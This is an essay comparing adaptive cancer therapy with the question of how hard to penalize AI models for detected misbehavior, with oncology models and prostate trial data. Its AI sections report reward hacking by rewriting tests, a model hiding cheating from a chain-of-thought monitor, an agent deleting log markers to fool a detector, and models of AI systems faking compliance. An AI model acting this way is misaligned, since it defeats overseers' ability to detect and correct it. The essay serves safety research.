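# Adaptive therapy versus maximum tolerated dose as a model for how hard to train AI systems against misbehavior

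## The two treatment strategies and the argument drawn from them

In adaptive therapy, doctors adjust or pause a cancer drug according to how the tumor responds, so that some of the cells the drug could kill stay alive. These drug-sensitive cells compete with drug-resistant ones for space and nutrients, which slows the resistant cells' growth. Gatenby, Silva and colleagues proposed it in *Adaptive Therapy* (2009) as an alternative to the usual practice of treating at the maximum tolerated dose, the largest amount of a drug a patient can take without unacceptable side effects.

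Developers of AI systems seem to face a similar choice. They train a model out of bad behavior by penalizing whatever a test detects, but every test misses some of it. If the misbehavior that the test misses resembles the resistant cells in a tumor, penalizing as hard as possible could make things worse.

### Why oncologists treat at the maximum tolerated dose

Treatment at the maximum tolerated dose aims to kill as many cancer cells as possible within the limits of what the rest of the body can stand. This seems sensible because any cancer cell left alive can divide, and treatment that doesn't cure the patient should at least buy time. Project Syndicate's *Does Curing Cancer Kill Patients?*, a first-person essay about the research behind adaptive therapy, traces the approach to Paul Ehrlich, the German Nobel laureate who imagined "magic bullets" that would strike tumor cells or microbes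 and spare everything else. Antibiotics later seemed to prove him right. Aggressive chemotherapy does consistently cure some cancers, such as Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer.

Most metastatic cancers, meaning those that have spread from where they began, do not respond to treatment like this, usually because of drug resistance. A resistant cell is one that the drug fails to kill or stop. It may pump the drug back out through its membrane, or repair its DNA faster than the drug can damage it. If the drug blocks a signal that the cell needs to grow, the cell may switch to a different signal. Some tumors contain resistant cells before the first dose, and others develop them during treatment. A tumor that has become resistant to one drug sometimes also resists others that work differently. *Molecular mechanisms of drug resistance*, a review that *Adaptive Therapy* cites, reports that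 resistance is believed to cause treatment failure in over 90% of patients with metastatic cancer. Typically, the tumor shrinks, sometimes dramatically, and then grows back from the resistant cells.

### What Gatenby proposed in 2009

Robert Gatenby, a mathematical oncologist, took his model from pest control. The diamondback moth appeared in Illinois in 1854 and spread throughout North America within five decades. Farmers tried to wipe it out with chemicals, which never worked for long, and in the late 1980s biologists found strains that resisted every known insecticide. Most farmers now spray only when the infestation passes some threshold, and they tolerate some moths as long as they get a decent crop.

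Applied to tumors, the argument begins with the observation that resistant cells are usually rare before treatment. Gatenby's explanation was that pumping out toxins uses energy and leaves a cell less for dividing, so without the drug, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones. A high dose kills the sensitive cells and removes this competition. In the models of Gatenby and colleagues, the resistant cells then grow faster than they would have if the sensitive cells had survived, an effect ecologists call competitive release. Gatenby also made the case to a general scientific readership in a *Nature* essay, *A change of strategy in the war on cancer* (2009). According to Discover's *A Novel Suggestion for Combating Cancer*, he argued there that heavy chemotherapy sometimes selects for resistant cells, which can spread rapidly once treatment stops.

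His alternative was to keep adjusting the dose to hold the tumor at a constant size. Later versions often use a threshold. *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* describes how doctors pause the drug, let the sensitive cells grow back a little, and resume when the tumor crosses a set limit. The first experimental support came from mice carrying a human ovarian cancer. Under conventional high-dose chemotherapy, the tumors regressed quickly, then came back and killed the mice. Mice on a continuously adjusted dose of the drug carboplatin were never cured but survived for a prolonged period. Gatenby and colleagues limited their claim of long-term survival to this one kind of tumor in mice, and trials in patients came later.

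The goal of turning cancer into a manageable chronic disease was not new. Science-Based Medicine's *Applying evolutionary principles to cancer treatment* complained at the time that Judah Folkman had already proposed it by the mid-1990s. Folkman wanted to do it by blocking the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumor. Gatenby added a different means of control, in which the doctor deliberately spares cells that the drug could kill, because they compete with drug-resistant cells.

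They are still cancer cells, though, and keeping them leaves the patient with a larger tumor. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* describes adaptive therapy as a trade-off between the danger of that larger tumor and the benefit of suppression, and places it mainly in metastatic disease, where a cure may be unlikely anyway. Its central assumption is that the two kinds of cell compete, with a cost of resistance as a further possibility. West, Kim and colleagues report in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* that "more is better" still prevails as the standard of care in oncology.

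### How developers train a model against misbehavior

Much of the training of current AI models is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards more likely. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about what the developers wanted.

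Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the reward is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it does not. A model can get the 1 by finding and fixing the fault, or by rewriting the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Researchers call the second method reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When the fault is difficult, the hack also gets a higher average reward. A model that fixes the fault in three attempts out of ten averages 0.3, while a model that rewrites the tests averages 1.

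The natural remedy is to add a detector, which is any test that flags misbehavior, and to subtract a penalty whenever it fires. In a simple version,

reward = *T* − *λF*

where *T* is 1 if the tests pass, *F* is 1 if the detector flags the attempt, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. An honest repair still earns 1. A rewritten test that the detector catches earns 1 − *λ*. A rewritten test that the detector misses earns 1, exactly as much as the honest repair. Raising *λ* pushes the middle figure down as far as anyone likes and does not move the other two at all. So the penalty separates flagged attempts from unflagged ones, and it separates bad behavior from good only to the extent that the detector does. None of this requires a model that wants to deceive anybody. It is enough that some unflagged hacks turn up during training and get rewarded.

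OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a real case. The detector was a second model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A model trained without any penalty wrote in its chain of thought that it would skip all the tests, and then did so. In another run, OpenAI lowered the reward whenever the detector flagged the reasoning. The model from that run wrote an innocuous-looking discussion of where the fault might lie, then replaced the check inside a test with an instruction that does nothing. It cheated less often than the unpenalized model and solved more tasks honestly, but the detector missed almost all the cheating that remained. The detector could not see the model's edits to the code, which made the cheating easier to hide.

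AI systems can also evade a detector by tampering with its input. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better-scoring versions produce descendants. The system's developers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had never run, and they detected such claims using markers in the logs. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

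In the parallel with cancer, the penalty corresponds to the drug, and training pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model away from flagged behavior, corresponds to the dose. Training pressure has several separate settings, so using a single term for it is a simplification. The sensitive cells correspond to detected misbehavior, which is what the detector used in training flags, and the resistant cells correspond to hidden misbehavior, which is what that detector misses.

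### The argument in five premises

1. Hidden forms of misbehavior exist in the model, or will arise during training.
2. Detected misbehavior holds hidden misbehavior back, as sensitive cells hold back resistant ones.
3. Harder training removes that check, so that hidden misbehavior spreads faster than it would under milder training.
4. Developers cannot eliminate misbehavior altogether, so containment, which means keeping its rate below a chosen level, is the better aim.
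5. Developers can measure the total level of misbehavior, hidden forms included, and can tolerate that level while training holds back.

The conclusion is that developers should train at less than full pressure.

The second premise, that visible misbehavior keeps hidden misbehavior down, distinguishes this argument from more familiar ones. Plenty of people accept that detectors miss some misbehavior and that training against such detectors is risky, but they can still see no use in leaving visible misbehavior alone. Leaving it alone is useful only if the second premise is true.

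The fourth premise matters because if a full-strength penalty could remove every form of misbehavior, a developer who held back would resemble a doctor who gave reduced chemotherapy for Hodgkin's lymphoma. Nobody yet knows how much misbehavior penalties can remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests experiments on one part of this question, whether training against a few examples of reward hacking removes a model's propensity to do it.

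Measurement is easier for the doctor than for the AI developer. Tumor volume includes both resistant and sensitive cells, so a doctor can hold the total steady without being able to tell them apart. But a count of flagged attempts excludes hidden misbehavior by definition, so a developer needs a second source of information that was not used in training to know the total.

### Who has argued for something like this

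Nobody seems to have published this argument using adaptive cancer therapy as a model for AI training. The five premises are a reconstruction, though several authors have made points similar to parts of it.

The worry about hidden misbehavior is the oldest part of the argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) grants that continued training could penalize some misaligned goals, but warns that a model sufficiently aware of its situation may misbehave in subtle ways it predicts will go undetected. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that punishing an AI for setting off a "bad thought" detector mostly teaches it to hide the thoughts. Neither work claims that visible misbehavior keeps hidden misbehavior in check.

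OpenAI comes closer to the practical conclusion. Its researchers advise against strong pressure on the chain of thought. They report that light pressure can produce more capable and better-aligned models, but caution that developers will find it hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intent. They advise restraint because heavy pressure ruins the chain of thought as a way to detect misbehavior. That reason is sound, and would hold even if detected and hidden misbehavior had no effect on each other.

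The closest formal relative is a model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They imagine a population of AI systems that copy themselves, with humans cutting the number of copies of any system they judge to be serving itself. A compliant system really does help humans, at a cost *c* to its own growth. A "display" system serves itself and pays a cost *c<sub>D</sub>* to look compliant. The humans misjudge a fraction *ε* of the compliant and the openly self-serving systems, and the penalty *π* is the share of its copies that a condemned system loses. With *m* as the basic rate of copying, the growth factors are

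compliant: *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*)

display: *m*(1 − *c<sub>D</sub>*)

Lo and Zhao work through a case with *c* = 0.10, *ε* = 0.10 and *c<sub>D</sub>* = 0.15, in which a further type of system can escape human control at a cost of 0.20. Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Openly self-serving systems grow fastest below that range, and display systems above it. At a penalty of 0.9, for example, compliant systems grow by 0.819*m* and display systems by 0.85*m*.

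So a moderate penalty beats a severe one, which resembles adaptive therapy, but the mechanism is quite different. The display systems' growth factor contains neither the penalty nor the number of openly self-serving systems, so removing the open offenders does not make the fakers grow any faster. A severe penalty instead hurts compliant systems that the humans have misjudged. If the humans never make that mistake (*ε* = 0), the penalty has no upper limit, as long as faking is more burdensome than complying. The remedy in this model is therefore fewer false accusations. Sparing healthy cells would not solve the problem in a tumor, because the drug would still free resistant cells from competition.

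Experience with antibiotics suggests the opposite advice, because doses too weak to stop susceptible bacteria select for resistant variants. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) compares populations of AI agents to bacteria and argues that exposure to weak safeguards is dangerous. An agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards without being contained can learn how to get around them, and that knowledge can then spread to other agents through files, prompts or code. The paper is more about safeguards around agents than about penalties in training.

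The two pieces of medical advice start from different situations. In Gatenby's models, resistant cells are in the tumor before treatment begins and there is little hope of a cure, so a heavy dose mainly removes the cells that compete with them. Chassang is concerned with agents that have not yet found a way past the safeguards, because half-measures give them the practice they need to find one. The first premise covers hidden misbehavior that already exists as well as any that has yet to arise, and the case for holding back is much weaker if most of it has yet to arise.

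## How sensitive cells hold back resistant ones

The case for adaptive therapy depends on how much faster resistant cells grow once the sensitive ones are gone, an effect called competitive release. Even in a model with two equations, this effect can be very large or almost zero.

### A two-equation example

Let *S* be the number of sensitive cells, *R* the number of resistant cells, and *N* = *S* + *R* the size of the tumor. The surrounding tissue can support at most *K* cells, and a cell with plenty of room multiplies at rate *r*. In the logistic model of growth, this rate falls in a straight line to zero as the tumor approaches *K*:

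d*S*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *N*/*K*)(1 − *D*)*S*

d*R*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *N*/*K*)*R*

*D* is the dose, scaled so that *D* = 1 just stops the sensitive cells from growing and a higher dose shrinks their number. It does not appear in the second equation because the drug does not affect resistant cells. Only competition for space, oxygen and glucose can slow them, and that depends on *N*, the total number of cells.

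Take a tumor at 70% of *K*, with resistant cells at 1% of *K*, and say that the cancer has progressed once the tumor exceeds its starting size. One option is to hold the tumor at exactly that size, killing just enough sensitive cells to make room for the new resistant ones. *N*/*K* then stays at 0.7 and *R* grows at a steady 0.3*r*. It fills the tumor once it has multiplied by 70, which takes

ln(70) / 0.3*r* ≈ 14.2/*r*

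The other option is to kill every sensitive cell at once. The resistant cells then start growing at 0.99*r*, more than three times as fast. They slow down as the tumor refills, but they are back to 0.3*r* only at the moment when it regains its starting size. Growing from 1% to 70% of *K* takes them

[ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.01/0.99)] / *r* ≈ 5.4/*r*

Containment therefore delays progression 2.6 times as long. The delays would be about 525 and 202 days at the growth rate of 0.027 per day that Strobl, West and colleagues (2021) use for prostate cancer in *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*.

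If the tumor is instead at 20% of *K*, with resistant cells still at 1% of *K*, holding the size constant gives about 3.7/*r* and removing the sensitive cells gives about 3.2/*r*. The advantage shrinks to 17%, mainly because the tumor is less crowded. Resistant cells already grow at 80% of their top speed, so removing their competitors can't speed them up much. They also make up a larger share of this smaller tumor, but that explains very little of the difference. With the same share as before, the times would be 5.3/*r* and 4.5/*r*, an advantage of 19%.

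Both types of cell have the same *r* here, so resistance doesn't slow a cell's growth. Gatenby's original argument relied on resistant cells growing more slowly, but adaptive therapy works in this example without that difference, because the sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones just by taking up room.

### When containment is the best possible strategy

The example is a special case of a theorem by Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*. They assume that the tumor has only sensitive cells and fully resistant cells, that extra sensitive cells never make resistant cells grow faster, and that new mutations during treatment are too few to matter. Under these assumptions, holding the tumor at exactly a chosen size until the last sensitive cell is gone keeps it from exceeding that size for as long as possible. Among treatments that eventually eliminate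 the sensitive cells, the worst is to eliminate them all on the first day.

The proof compares treatments at the same number of resistant cells. Holding the tumor at the chosen size limit keeps as many sensitive cells as the limit allows, so the resistant cells grow as slowly as possible. This is true at every number of resistant cells until they fill the whole tumor, so this treatment delays that point for as long as possible, whatever the exact shape of the growth curve.

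How much time containment gains does depend on the growth curve. For their calculations Viossat and Noble use the Gompertz model, in which cells multiply at a rate *ρ* ln(*K*/*N*). Growth slows by the same amount every time the tumor doubles, so competition is noticeable even in a tumor far below its capacity. If the tumor starts at size *N*₀ with *R*₀ resistant cells, and

*x* = ln(*N*₀/*R*₀) / ln(*K*/*N*₀)

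then progression takes *x*/*ρ* under containment and ln(1 + *x*)/*ρ* if the sensitive cells vanish at once. The gap widens as *x* increases, so containment has the most to offer when the tumor is large and resistant cells are very rare. Rarity matters because a drug that kills nearly the whole tumor leaves the survivors with a great deal of empty room.

Viossat and Noble's standard tumor has 10 billion cells, of which 230,000 are resistant, and a capacity of 2 trillion. That makes *x* about 2, and the two times are 340 days for containment and 186 for removal. Because this tumor fills only 0.5% of its capacity, containment in the logistic model would last less than 1% longer than removal with the same starting numbers. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from the choice of growth law. Viossat and Noble defend their choice by arguing that Gompertz curves describe tumor growth better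 than logistic ones, but they also say that researchers still know little about how cells inside a tumor interact. They propose measuring this competition directly by removing sensitive cells in an experiment and seeing how much faster the resistant ones grow.

The dose needed to hold a tumor steady, *D* = *N*/*S*, rises as the sensitive cells dwindle, but patients can tolerate only a limited dose. If that limit is *D* = 2, the doctor loses control once half the cells are resistant. In the simulations, this limit reduces the 340 days to 318. It also makes full-dose treatment less harmful, because the drug takes time to kill the sensitive cells, which keep competing in the meantime. Full dose then delays progression for 236 days, compared with 186 if the sensitive cells are removed instantly. The table gives more of Viossat and Noble's results, in days from the start of treatment.

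| Treatment | Exceeds starting size | Exceeds 7 times starting size | Reaches lethal size (50 times starting size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Full dose throughout | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Best constant dose for delaying progression | 303 | 397 | 549 |
| Full dose on and off, between half and all of starting size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
| Held at starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Held at 7 times starting size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

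No treatment is best on every measure. Of the treatments compared, letting the tumor grow to seven times its initial size before treating it gives the longest survival, but by the usual definition the cancer progresses immediately. In theory, survival would be longest if the tumor were held just below its lethal size. Viossat and Noble call this extremely dangerous, because the patient would soon die if the doctor slightly overestimated the lethal size. They recommend that trials begin by holding tumors near their initial size.

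In the third row, one constant dose does nearly as well as containment, but the right dose differs from patient to patient and nobody knows it in advance. Doctors can find it by adjusting the dose to the tumor's response, without measuring growth rates or counting resistant cells.

None of these strategies controls the tumor indefinitely. Viossat and Noble find that indefinite control would require sensitive cells to suppress resistant cells much more strongly than resistant cells suppress one another. If a resistant tumor could grow to 2 trillion cells and the patient could tolerate 70 billion, each sensitive cell would have to suppress resistant cells as much as about 29 resistant cells do. If suppression is weaker than required, resistant cells keep increasing under containment, and treatment affects only how quickly they increase.

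### Drugs that attack dividing cells

Many chemotherapy drugs kill only cells that are dividing. Models that include this, such as the equations above, are called Norton-Simon models. They cause a difficulty for the original proof, which Alvarez and Viossat (2022) tried to resolve in *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models*.

In a crowded tumor fewer cells divide, so fewer are vulnerable to the drug. Extra resistant cells add to the crowding and so shield the sensitive ones. Viossat and Noble argued, roughly, that a harsher treatment leaves fewer sensitive cells, so resistant cells multiply and keep the sensitive population small, and the difference between the treatments persists. With shielding, the extra resistant cells might instead help the sensitive ones survive, and the difference could conceivably reverse.

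Alvarez and Viossat get around this by comparing tumors when they have the same number of resistant cells, even if they reach that number at different times. Suppose that at each such number the tumor is larger under treatment A than under treatment B. Resistant cells then face more competition under A, so they reach each number later, and at any given time there are fewer of them under A. This recovers essentially all the earlier results. Full dose produces more resistant cells than any other treatment at all times, and containment produces the fewest of any treatment that switches to full dose once the tumor outgrows its limit.

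### Cell turnover and the cost of resistance

The logistic example also left out natural cell death. Tumor cells starve, and the immune system kills some of them. Strobl and colleagues add a death rate *d* that is the same for both types, so that resistant cells grow at

*r*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *d*

Suppose the death rate *d* is 0.1*r*. In the tumor held at 70% of capacity, resistant cells grow at 0.2*r* instead of 0.3*r*, and progression takes 21.2/*r*. With the sensitive cells gone, it takes 6.4/*r*. Containment therefore delays progression 3.3 times as long as removal does, up from 2.6 times without deaths. The ratio rises because deaths subtract the same amount from fast and slow growth, which is a larger proportion of slow growth. At a death rate of 0.3*r*, resistant cells could never outgrow the tumor's starting size under either treatment.

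Turnover also changes how much containment benefits when resistance slows cell division. Without turnover, halving the division rate of resistant cells doubles how long both containment and removal last. The patient gains more days from containment, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. With a death rate of 0.1*r* and resistant cells that divide 20% more slowly than sensitive ones, the resistant cells' growth rate in the contained tumor falls from 0.2*r* to 0.14*r*, a drop of 30%, and containment lasts 3.6 times as long as removal.

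Strobl and colleagues simulated a protocol closer to what doctors do. It stops the drug when the tumor has shrunk by half and restarts it when the tumor is back to its original size. The cancer counts as having progressed once the tumor is 20% larger than that. With neither turnover nor a cost of resistance, the protocol delayed progression by 3 to 104 days compared with continuous treatment when 1% of the tumor's cells were resistant at the start, and by 19 to 211 days when 0.1% were. The delays were longer in more crowded tumors. When 10% of the cells were resistant, the tumor never shrank enough to trigger a pause, so the patient got continuous treatment.

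It is unclear whether resistance usually puts cells at a disadvantage when no drug is present. In one laboratory experiment that Strobl and colleagues cite, breast cancer cells resistant to the drug doxorubicin divided 50% more slowly than sensitive ones. In a repeat of the experiment with cells growing in three-dimensional clumps, the resistant cells grew faster, but they lost this advantage when there was less glucose. Results in plants are also mixed. Of 88 studies in one survey, 44 found a disadvantage, 40 found no difference and 4 found a benefit. A recent review for clinicians, *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026), describes the disadvantage as common but not universal.

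Modelers also disagree about how much the cost of resistance matters. *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* (2021) describes a model of colorectal cancer in which adaptive therapy has a negligible advantage unless the two cell types differ substantially in fitness. In *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* (2022), which gives each cell a position in the tumor, a cost without turnover slows progression under both protocols and adds little to competition. By contrast, in the simulations in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* (2022), turnover made little difference in most protocols, and the cost of resistance mattered more. But those simulations gave each cell type the same doubling time at high and low turnover, which removes the slower net growth through which turnover helps containment in the example above.

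Strobl and colleagues also looked for the effect in patients, using records from 67 men with prostate cancer whose doctors had paused and resumed hormone treatment according to the level of PSA, a blood protein used as a marker of tumor size. The model failed to fit 15 of them. Among the rest, neither estimated turnover nor estimated cost differed significantly between men who relapsed and men who didn't, but the sum of the two was lower in those who relapsed. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak because nobody measured turnover or cost directly, and patients with a high estimate for one tended to have a low estimate for the other. That pattern could be a fact about tumors, or it could mean that only the combination can be estimated from PSA records.

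### New resistant mutants

Sensitive cells compete with resistant ones, but any that survive treatment may also divide and produce resistant mutants. This is one of the traditional reasons for killing as many sensitive cells as possible.

Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben discussed this conflict in *The evolution of drug resistance and the curious orthodoxy of aggressive chemotherapy* (2011), which is mainly about infections, with malaria as its chief example. Killing pathogens quickly leaves fewer opportunities for a resistance mutation, and doctors often tell patients to finish a course of drugs for that reason. But killing them quickly also gives the greatest possible advantage to any resistant pathogens already present. They concluded that treatment should impose no more selection than necessary.

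Read later analyzed the problem mathematically with Elsa Hansen and Robert Woods, for both infections and tumors. According to ecancer, they found that containment is better in some situations and that aggressive treatment might be best in others. In Strobl and colleagues' summary, the choice depends on how many resistant cells there are at the start and on whether new ones come mostly from existing resistant cells dividing or from sensitive cells mutating.

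In the logistic example, adding one sensitive cell to the tumor slows the growth of the existing resistant cells by a total of *rR*/*K* cells per unit of time. If a fraction *τ* of its offspring are resistant mutants, the added cell also produces resistant cells at a rate of *τr*(1 − *N*/*K*). In the tumor at 70% of capacity, with resistant cells at 1% of capacity and Viossat and Noble's mutation rate of one in a million, the first effect is more than 30,000 times the second. But if there are no resistant cells yet, competition has nothing to slow, and each extra sensitive cell in a tumor below half its capacity only increases the supply of mutants.

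Real cases lie between these extremes. Alvarez and Viossat consider a tumor in which all the resistant cells at the start of treatment came from earlier mutations. Under Gompertz growth, competition outweighs mutation in any tumor large enough to detect. Under logistic growth, competition outweighs mutation in a tumor of 10 billion cells only if the tumor's carrying capacity is below about 250 billion cells, and the usual estimates are in the trillions. This condition is easier to meet if the model describes crowding in one spot instead of across the whole tumor.

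The case for containment can be weaker here when resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones, because fewer of them are present at the start and competition has less to hold back. If they grow more than about 19% slower, Alvarez and Viossat can no longer prove their result even for the Gompertz model. They note that Hansen, Woods and Read had found something similar. This does not show that full dose is better in such cases, and Viossat and Noble's calculations suggest that new mutations would make full dose only marginally better.

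### The harm done by a larger tumor

Most of these models treat the tumor as harmless until it reaches a size limit. Viossat and Noble acknowledge that keeping a large tumor in the body might lead to new metastases, the wasting that often accompanies cancer, or more aggressive cells. Their model leaves out these harms, as well as benefits such as lower drug toxicity.

An especially important assumption in Alvarez and Viossat's model is that the patient dies when the tumor reaches a critical size. They point out that this favors containment. Citing work by Mistry, they say that if the risk of death instead rises steadily with tumor size, expected survival may be shorter under containment than under aggressive treatment.

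In the logistic example one can see exactly how this happens. Resistant cells grow at *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), so adding up their growth until time *t* gives

ln(*R*(*t*)/*R*₀) = *rt* − (*r*/*K*) × *B*(*t*)

where *B*(*t*) is the accumulated burden, meaning the size of the tumor added up over time. The only way for one treatment to have fewer resistant cells than another on a given date is to have had a larger accumulated burden by then. In the tumor that starts at 70% of capacity, for instance, removing the sensitive cells leads to a burden of 1.2*K*/*r* by the time of progression at 5.4/*r*. Containment has reached 3.8*K*/*r* by the same date.

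If a patient's risk of dying at each moment were proportional to the size of the tumor, containment in this model could never improve the chance of being alive on any date. Containment helps only if large tumors are disproportionately dangerous, so that many months with a medium-sized tumor are better than a few months with a small one followed by a very large one. That may well be true of many cancers, but it depends on how tumors kill people, and competitive release alone does not establish it.

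### When full dose delays progression longer

Full dose can be better even without mutations or any harm below the limit. The next table gives the time to progression, in units of 1/*r*, for the logistic example without turnover or a cost of resistance, now with the dose limit of *D* = 2.

| Starting size | Held constant, no dose limit | Sensitive cells removed at once | Held constant, dose limited | Full dose throughout, dose limited |
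|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of *K* | 14.2 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 20% of *K* | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Containment still delays progression much longer in the crowded tumor, but full dose now delays it longer in the sparse one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares treatments without a dose limit. With a limit, containment still guarantees fewer resistant cells, but not later progression. When the sparse tumor under containment begins to outgrow its starting size, its resistant cells amount to 10% of *K*, compared with nearly 13% under full dose. But the contained tumor also has as many sensitive cells as resistant ones, while the fully dosed tumor has hardly any, so the contained tumor is larger. If progression were defined as doubling in size, containment would delay it longer, for 4.7/*r* compared with 4.4/*r* under full dose.

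Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched more systematically for such cases in *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*. They simulated a protocol that gives full doses until the tumor shrinks to a chosen fraction of its starting size, then pauses until it has grown back. The resistant cells in their model divide 23% more slowly than the sensitive ones, which might be expected to help adaptive therapy. When the tumor started above 60% of capacity, adaptive therapy delayed progression longer than full dose at every pause threshold they tried. Below 30%, it did so at some thresholds at most. When the tumor was very small and a relatively large share of its cells were resistant, full dose delayed progression longer at every threshold. They attribute this to a small tumor having spare resources, so that letting sensitive cells recover hardly slows the resistant ones.

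Pausing treatment worked best when the tumor had shrunk only slightly from its starting size. Sun and colleagues used 98% of that size as an example, but conceded that switching treatment on and off so often would require unrealistically precise monitoring. The more usual 50% threshold gives up part of the benefit. Moving the threshold also makes the time to progression jump up and down, because it changes how many complete cycles fit in before the drug fails. These results come from simulations that used parameters from earlier studies and no patient data, so the 30% and 60% figures describe the model more than real tumors.

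If the resistant cells are only partly resistant, the drug can slow them directly, and Viossat and Noble find that it may be better to switch to full dose before containment fails. Assuming only two types of cell is also a simplification, and the model behind the first prostate cancer trial used three. Strobl and colleagues warn that the conditions that make adaptive therapy look best in simulations, high cell turnover and a large fitness penalty for resistance, also leave very few cells alive at the low point of full-dose treatment. The tumors that seem to gain most from containment are therefore the ones that full dose only just fails to cure, and in some real patients it might have cured them.

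Finally, sensitive and resistant cells may not compete. They might grow in different parts of the body, or in a tumor with room for both. Resistant cells then grow at the same speed whether or not treatment kills the sensitive ones, and sparing the sensitive ones only makes the tumor larger. Viossat and Noble expect containment to do worse than full dose in that case, so the argument about AI training depends heavily on its second premise, that detected and hidden misbehavior compete.

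## What the patient trials show

The first trial of adaptive therapy in patients began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida, where Gatenby works. The men in it did far better than similar men on standard treatment, but the trial had only 17 patients and no randomized comparison group.

### The stopping and restarting rule

The patients had metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer, meaning that it had spread and was growing even though treatment had cut their testosterone to the level of a castrated man's. Some prostate tumors keep growing in these conditions by making their own testosterone with the enzyme CYP17A1, which the drug abiraterone blocks.

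Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, describe the rule that the doctors followed. It relies on PSA, the blood marker of tumor size:

1. Record the patient's PSA before he takes any abiraterone.
2. Give him the standard daily dose until his PSA is below half that value.
3. Stop the drug.
4. Restart it when his PSA is back to its starting value, and repeat from step 2.

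A man with a starting PSA of 40 would therefore stop abiraterone when his PSA fell below 20 and restart when it reached 40 again. Patients took either the full daily dose or none. They paused only abiraterone and stayed on the background treatment that suppresses testosterone. They had a blood test about once a month and scans every three months. A cycle took from three months to more than a year, so no fixed schedule would have suited every patient.

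### The model behind the rule

Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues simulated this rule in a model with three kinds of prostate cancer cell. T+ cells need testosterone but can't make it. TP cells make their own, and T+ cells depend on it. T− cells don't need testosterone, so abiraterone doesn't affect them. When the drug stops TP cells from making testosterone, TP and T+ cells both decline, leaving the T− cells free to grow.

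Each type follows the equation

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *r<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − Σ*<sub>j</sub>* *a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*)

This is the logistic model with different weights for different competitors. Each type *i* has its own number of cells *x<sub>i</sub>*, growth rate *r<sub>i</sub>* and capacity *K<sub>i</sub>*. The coefficient *a<sub>ij</sub>* is how much one cell of type *j* slows the growth of type *i*, relative to one more cell of type *i*. Abiraterone cuts the capacity of TP cells from 10,000 to 100 and the capacity of T+ cells from 1.5 to 0.5 per TP cell. The capacity of T− cells stays at 10,000.

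Nobody had measured the competition coefficients, so Zhang and colleagues used published work and the judgment of prostate oncologists to limit how they could be ordered by size, and found 22 orderings that fit. In 12 of these, the tumor has no T− cells before treatment, and the simulated rule can keep it cycling. In four, T− cells are present but rare, and the rule greatly delays progression. In the other six, T− cells make up at least 20% of the tumor, and PSA never falls by half. The trial admitted only men whose PSA had already fallen by half on abiraterone, so it left out the patients for whom the model predicted no benefit.

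### Results in 2017 and 2022

At the time of the 2017 paper, 11 men had been on the trial for more than ten months. Scans had shown progression in one of them, compared with 14 of 16 other Moffitt patients who took abiraterone continuously. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the median time to progression in the adaptive group was at least 27 months. It was 14 months in the comparison group and about 16.5 months in an earlier phase 3 trial, in which 546 patients took the drug. The adaptive group had used 47% as much abiraterone as continuous treatment would have.

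In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) reported data on all 17 men up to January 2022.

| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |
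| Average share of time off abiraterone | 46% | 0% |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, which means men in the adaptive group died at 41% of the rate in the continuous group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with anything from an 80% reduction in the death rate to a 17% reduction. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but this interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which is still decent evidence against chance.

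Using less of an expensive drug also saves money. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a small study in which the yearly cost of treatment per patient fell from $146,782 to $79,093.

The two groups' progression figures need to be compared with care, because the trial counted progression only if it happened while a man was taking abiraterone. Men on continuous treatment were always taking it, so any progression counted. In the adaptive group, a man whose scans showed progression during a pause restarted the drug, and if the cancer responded he went back to cycling. "Time to progression" in that group is therefore closer to the time until abiraterone stopped working.

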